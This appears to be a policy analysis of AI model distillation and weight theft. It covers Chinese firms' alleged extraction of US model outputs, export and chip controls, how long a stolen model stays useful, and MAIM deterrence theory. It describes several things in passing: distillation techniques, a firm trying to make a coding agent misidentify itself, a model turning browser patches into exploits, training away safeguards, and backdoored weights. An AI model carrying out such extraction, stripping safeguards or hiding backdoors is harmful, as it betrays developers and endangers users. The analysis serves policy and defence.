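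In June a panel of American agencies approved the much heavier penalty of adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to a trade blacklist called the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Iklé had warned that this would happen to sanctions. The law was also little help because export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported for Fortune. The Pentagon did add Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies in June, a designation Alibaba is challenging.

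One American measure restricted Anthropic, itself a victim of distillation. On 12 June, two days after Anthropic wrote to the senators, the Commerce Department restricted the company's newest Mythos and Fable models because officials feared that Chinese military intelligence would use them. In response, Anthropic switched both off for all customers worldwide.

*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China warned of countermeasures against any American attempt to constrain Chinese models. In October the commerce ministry called the order against DeepSeek an abuse of national security and demanded that Washington revoke both the order and the sanctions. The ministry did not say what China would do if Washington refused.

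### What the American agencies could establish

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the fullest official account of the distillation, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the charges company by company. The agencies allege that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that MiniMax tried to convince Anthropic's coding tool that it was a MiniMax product. They also disputed DeepSeek's claim to have trained a leading model for $5.6 million, saying the figure left out the cost of producing the distilled data.

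In DeepSeek's case, the account came too late to prevent anything. The agencies linked the company's distillation to V3 and R1, which it had released by January 2025, twenty months earlier, with weights that anyone could download.

The agencies' only statement about Beijing's role was that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that they offered no direct evidence of state direction, and CyberScoop describes their finding as tacit encouragement. In 2015 China promised not to conduct or knowingly support commercial hacking. A government can know about a campaign without supporting it, so China could have known about all of these campaigns without breaking a promise worded that way. To cover distillation, an agreement would have to require each government to stop distillation by companies on its territory once it had been told about it.

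### Cutting off the supply of answers

The agencies advised American companies to share warnings and to watch for new accounts that hit their usage limits immediately. They also recommended secretly giving suspected distillers worse answers, such as ones with shallower reasoning. This spoils what a distiller collects after detection and leaves it unsure which answers to trust, a response that has no equivalent in the theft of weights. However, customers wrongly suspected of distilling would also get worse answers without knowing why.

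According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic went further in October. It stopped users from altering earlier parts of a conversation to draw out Claude's reasoning, and it kept older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. It also cut suspected distillers' quotas and charged for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing useful. Anthropic reported that the changes had reduced the amount of reasoning distillers could extract by 90 to 99 per cent, and that its detection system wrongly flagged fewer than one case in 1,000. It admitted that it had lost revenue and might disrupt legitimate users, and asked other American companies to do the same so that distillers would not move to them.

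A month later there were signs that this was working. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. The article relies on anonymous sources, and new American limits on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad were also threatening to push the release into 2027. Z.AI also released a smaller model that month, GLM-5.4, which it said matched models three or four times its size. The safeguards have probably delayed Z.AI, but nobody has shown by how much.

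A company can also distil a model without using the owner's service. Martindale reported that laboratories may buy other people's conversations with a model from third parties. Even if the owner blocks every suspicious account, it cannot take back conversations that ordinary customers have already saved.

### Talks that left theft out

Kratsios issued his memo in April, weeks before Trump was due in Beijing. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) predicted that Trump would use the May summit to press for economic concessions and reset parts of the relationship. The June decision not to blacklist DeepSeek fits those priorities.

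During Xi Jinping's three-day visit to Washington in September, the US and China agreed to set up an AI incident channel and hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The White House fact sheet calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the fact sheet does not define an incident. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Under a definition like that, an American official might be able to report a stolen model through the channel, but it would be harder to justify reporting a distillation campaign in which 25,000 accounts each asked 26 questions a day.

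Wu's account of the two governments' statements covers tariffs, coal, rare earths, drug ingredients and military hotlines, but not distillation or stolen models. The July statement by the Asia-Pacific economies did mention intellectual property, but Beijing does not accept that distillation violates it.

When China's commerce ministry protested against the October sanctions and the DeepSeek order, it urged the United States to "make good use" of the new AI dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). If China intends to raise the sanctions there, it will answer American complaints about copying with complaints of its own, much as the United States and Russia traded grievances in the INF treaty's commission.

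### Whether to sign anything

Some American officials oppose any binding rules. After the September summit Kratsios wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". David Sacks, another Trump adviser, has suggested that companies' own defences reduce the need for the government to step in, at least over Chinese models that anyone can download.

The sceptics' practical objection is that nobody could verify a promise about AI. That is largely right for stolen weights, but distillation is easier to observe because every question passes through the victim's servers. The difficulty is proving who sent the questions and on whose orders. Three American agencies with access to secret intelligence concluded only that awareness was "likely". China would also have to accept the records of a private American company that wants its Chinese rivals shut out. The two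 sides could appoint a neutral examiner to check the records, but these would include other customers' conversations, which the company might be unable or unwilling to hand over.

A signed pledge could also make Washington slower to complain. The administration had already spared DeepSeek to keep relations calm, and accusing Beijing of breaking the pledge would put it at risk too.

The argument for shared rules now is that few actors are involved. The September advisory concerned six Chinese companies and the models of four American ones, and two governments have authority over all ten. That will change if laboratories publish the weights of models they made by distillation. Anthropic warned that open release would spread the copied abilities beyond any single government's control, and other developers could then distil those models. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization,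 a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability between the countries "more durable and institutionalized". The two governments would need such contacts to run any agreement on copying.

A narrow agreement might avoid part of the sceptics' objection. Each government could promise to investigate and shut down reselling networks on its territory within, say, two weeks of receiving evidence. Neither side would have to prove what the other's leaders had known, and the company that complained could see whether the traffic stopped. Resellers could still reappear under new names, as they do when Anthropic bans their accounts, so repeat complaints would be a better test of the agreement than the number of closures.

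China has little reason to sign as things stand. Signing would mean accepting that its companies had done something wrong. It would also help close one of the main routes to the best American models, which their makers do not legally sell in China. The United States could offer to leave DeepSeek off the blacklist or to withdraw the order against the company. But officials defend that order as protection for government data, so they would find it hard to trade away without admitting that it was a punishment.

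## Keeping a thief from using stolen weights

Stolen weights are as good as the original, unlike a distilled model, which is worse than the one it imitates. But a thief still has to run them, so the owner's side may be able to limit the benefit after the theft without recovering the file. It could keep the thief short of chips, make the stolen model obsolete, or sabotage the data centre where the thief runs it.

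### The chips a stolen model needs

To run a model, a computer has to hold all the weights in its chips' memory. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, has 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes. Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 35 H100s could hold the model, and 40, or five standard servers, would leave some room for the calculations.

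Forty chips are not expensive for a government or a large company. One alleged smuggling case listed in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) involved 5,600 H100s worth $140 million, or $25,000 each. At that price, 40 would cost about $1 million. A thief who rounded each weight to four bits, as the programmer who ran LLaMA on a laptop did, would need about half as many.

One copy serves few people, though. As a made-up example, suppose the 40 chips produce 5,000 tokens a second and a programmer working with an AI agent uses a million tokens a day. The copy could then serve about 430 programmers. Serving ten million would take more than 900,000 H100s, at least a third of the AI computing power analysts think China has. A thief who wanted to sell the model widely would have to take those chips from models it already runs. Even model owners are short of chips, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch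 Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

A thief could run a stolen model as a research assistant on a few servers, but would need a large cluster to find out which of its ideas were good. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide, which is too little to detect reliably. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so laboratories have to test the promising ones at scale. It is not publicly known how much a shortage of chips slows research at the leading laboratories.

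### What chip controls achieve

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. By that estimate, China had about two million H100 equivalents in total, or 9 per cent of the world's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives higher estimates of 2.7 million, from counting chips, and 2.8 million, from estimating the work that Chinese companies do with them.

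The smuggling estimate is uncertain because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that these sources covered between 10 and 80 per cent of the total, compared the result with a separate estimate of sales by dealers inside China, and estimated a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Customs records also point to smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

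On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other companies kept supplying it with Nvidia chips. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) complains that Huang would not or could not tell the senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and points out that the rules still let American sellers supply Chinese firms inside the United States.

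Washington has both loosened and tightened its chip export controls. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed to consider exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). By 24 February Nvidia had sold none there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). On 15 November BIS (2026) announced a rule aimed at chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

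Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule on renting requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing companies based in China with more than 12 million points of "total processing performance", the government's measure of a chip's power. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 of them, enough to run nineteen copies of a model the size of Kimi K3. The threshold makes sense for a rule meant to stop Chinese laboratories from training large models abroad, but a thief could stay far below it. The same rule abolished the export category that the Biden administration had created for model weights, so American export law now limits a foreign state's use of a model mainly by limiting its access to chips.

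Chips with built-in controls might help. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest that a chip could work out which country it is in from how long signals take to reach it, and shut down if someone had moved it without permission. It could also stop working unless the seller periodically renewed its authorisation. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, and they expect location tracking to need either new chips or a second processor fitted alongside existing ones. A thief would be very unlikely to agree to have one fitted, so tracking would do little about the chips already in China.

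Controls on nuclear materials worked because the minimum needed for a bomb was hard to obtain. The Soviet Union had the design four years before it had enough plutonium to use it, and even the best designers need several kilograms of enriched uranium. But using a stolen model takes a minimum of only 20 to 40 chips, and China has around two million.

Early detection of a theft would therefore help mainly against a thief who still had to gather chips, such as a small state or someone who wanted to serve millions of customers. The victim's government could refuse doubtful export licences and ask cloud companies to check certain customers more closely, and each delay would lengthen the thief's time to benefit. Even the earliest detection would come too late to stop a large state that wanted only a few copies, because it would already have the chips running.

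Even a few running copies of a stolen model can do serious harm. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI gave Z.AI's open model GLM 5.3 security fixes for Firefox that the browser's makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Each attack needed only one click by the victim. A criminal gang could afford that, and a stolen model would presumably be better at hacking, because open models trail the best closed ones by six or seven months in that ability.

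### How long a stolen model stays ahead

A thief gains only as long as the stolen model is better than what it could have had anyway. If the thief's own models are L months behind the stolen one, and it needs D months to get the copy working, then

$$\text{useful months} = L - D$$

Suppose a laboratory is six months behind the model it steals. It spends two months adapting its software, training away the safeguards and testing the result. It can then use the model for four months before its own research would have produced one as good. If getting the copy to work had taken six months, the laboratory would have gained nothing from the theft.

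Several groups measure this lag, with different results. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of ability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, used its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How far behind are open models* used 17 tests, eight of which have private questions. The last column is based on the assumption that a thief takes two months to deploy the copy.

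| Source | Comparison | Gap in months | Useful months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) | 5 (2 to 12) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, early 2026 | 4 | 2 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the leading models, April 2026 | 8 | 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed models on private tests | 8 to 10 | 6 to 8 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed models on public tests | 4 to 6 | 2 to 4 |
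| Epoch AI | Open and closed models at hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 | 4 to 5 |

The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train their models on public questions. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that Kimi K3 had shrunk the gap far faster than anyone expected, but K3 beat Claude Fable 5, released the month before, on only 12 of Moonshot's own 35 tests. If the American agencies are right that Moonshot used Fable 5 to train K3, a laboratory that had copied nothing would be further behind than the measured gap suggests. A thief might also take an unreleased model, and would then gain more time than any of these figures suggest.

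Open models limit what most thieves can gain. A criminal gang or a small state can catch up without training its own model, by downloading whatever the Chinese laboratories publish. For such a thief, L is at most the gap between open and closed models. This limit holds only as long as developers keep publishing their best work.

Chip controls and safeguards against distillation, both described above, slow a rival's own research, so L grows and a stolen model stays useful for longer. Chip controls partly make up for this by making the copy harder to run at scale. Safeguards against distillation have no such offsetting effect, which supports Anthropic's view that theft becomes comparatively more attractive as other routes close.

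If the owner detects the theft on the first day, defenders have the months the thief needs to deploy the model. They can use the owner's copy to fix software flaws before the thief is ready to exploit them. If the owner detects the theft in the fourth month of the example, the thief has already had the model working for two months. By the seventh month, the thief's advantage has ended without any action by the owner, and detection is useful mainly for preventing the next theft. Early detection does not shorten L, because the thief's own progress determines it. The owner also cannot easily release a better model sooner, since it is presumably already working as fast as it can.

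### A stolen model that does research

This estimate treats a model as a product that goes out of date. The estimate fails if the model can speed up research on the next one, because the thief then keeps part of the gain after the model is obsolete.

Suppose that the stolen model doubles the speed of its user's research, and that any model as good would do the same. The laboratory in the example would have reached that speed by itself in the sixth month. With the stolen copy it reaches it in the second, and in the four months between it does eight months of work at the old speed instead of four. After that it works no faster than it would have done without the theft, but it keeps the extra four months of work. If the model multiplies the speed of research by s, the permanent gain, in months of work at the old speed, is

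$$(s-1)(L-D)$$

Hendrycks and colleagues use a tenfold speed-up as their example of what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. At that speed, the laboratory would gain 36 months of work at the old pace, which it could do in 3.6 months. The theft therefore brings each of its later models forward by 3.6 months, compared with two months if research doubles in speed.

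So the objection is sound, but its importance depends on how much a few months matter. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". If he is right, a thief sped up by a few months might deny the owner that advantage, or take it. The calculation also assumes that the thief can use the model as fully as its owner. A thief with fewer chips for experiments would get a smaller speed-up, so chip controls may matter more here than they do against hackers.

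Knowing about the theft early may even do harm. The victim's government would learn that its lead had shrunk, and the obvious response is to speed up its own AI development. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials who think they are losing an AI race might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control of their own systems.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* was written by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI). The paper expects states to see a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, as a threat to their survival. A rival that controlled such a system could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control of it would endanger everyone. The paper therefore expects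 other states to sabotage the project before it is finished. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

They set out a ladder of hostile acts that starts with spying on a developer's staff and communications. The next step is covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. A state could then openly attack data centres and their power supplies, first with hackers and then with missiles. At the top of the ladder, it would threaten things unrelated to AI. They argue that developers could not defend themselves, since no one can protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground takes three to five times as long. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to make the ladder clear to each other, build data centres away from cities and let rivals inspect them.

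Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* splits the argument into three claims, with China as the state that is behind. The first is that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, which Delaney thinks is about 70 per cent likely. The second is that China would then delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and the third is that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Delaney puts each of these at 60 per cent, which makes the whole sequence about 25 per cent likely. These are one researcher's judgements, but separating the steps helps readers see which one they doubt.

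Critics doubt that states would have good enough intelligence to make such threats safely. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation worry about a premature attack based on poor intelligence, and that Jason Ross Arnold worries about sudden jumps in ability that surprise rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would have these dangers, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce them. That is partly fair, but the inspections do not exist yet, and until they do, a state would have to rely on the same poor intelligence when deciding whether to attack.

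It is also unclear where the red lines are, meaning the points at which a state would attack. Delaney notes that a country could add chips and enlarge its training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war. David Abecassis argues that the obvious red line, an intelligence recursion, might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that if those projections are wrong, states could agree on earlier red lines. They add that vague threats can still deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat.

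The two sides disagree most about the risk of escalation. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and doubt that it would deter states, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act, and that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the project down. They compare sabotage of an AI project with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran's enriched uranium seems to have survived the bombing, which makes the comparison less encouraging than they intend.

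### Where a copied file fits

Hendrycks and colleagues class stealing weights as covert sabotage, one step above spying, so they treat theft as a way to restrain the leader rather than a breach to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models. Delaney likewise thinks that a country able to steal weights until late in the race might never need to sabotage anything, although it might lack the chips to compete even with the same model.

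If both sides kept a no-theft pledge, the country that was behind would have fewer peaceful ways to stay in the race. This is a serious argument against a pledge for anyone who expects one country to gain overwhelming power from AI. The argument is much weaker while the leading countries are a few months apart and theft mostly gives the thief a few months of use.

The scheme also affects how hard an owner should try to prevent theft. Hendrycks and colleagues think that security strong enough to keep out a superpower is implausible, and that trying for it would drive away foreign researchers and alarm rivals. They give priority to keeping weights from terrorists, and regard the public release of a dangerous model as a greater threat than its theft by another great power. Delaney goes further and suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not want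 laboratories to reach the highest security level.

The injured state could also try to sabotage the thief. MAIM depends on targets that nobody can hide, since leading AI projects fill enormous buildings with billions of dollars' worth of hardware that gives off a great deal of heat. But a stolen copy fits on a few portable drives and runs on a handful of servers, and hackers who deleted it could not be sure there wasn't another copy. Sabotage could work only against a thief that used the model at scale, for instance by running thousands of copies as researchers, because that would take a data centre big enough to find.

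For that kind of thief, early detection would help the victim know where to look. The victim's intelligence agencies could watch for new data centres and unusual chip purchases, and start with the mildest act on the ladder. They would first have to identify the thief. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a threat of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who carried it out. But a state that sabotaged the wrong country's data centre in response to a theft would start a conflict with a country that had stolen nothing. If the thief used only a few servers, the victim could identify it and still not know where the copy was.

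Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies announce that their weights contain hidden backdoors, so that anyone who ran a stolen copy might be exposed to attack. The announcement could be true or a bluff. The owner would not need to search for stolen copies, because the warning would apply to all of them, including those whose theft went unnoticed. A military would hesitate to rely on a model that might have a backdoor. A company that detected a theft could repeat the warning while the thief was still deciding how to use the model. But the thief could retrain the model to try to remove a backdoor, or run it on a closed network that an outside attacker could not reach. The owner's customers would also want to know whether their copies had backdoors.
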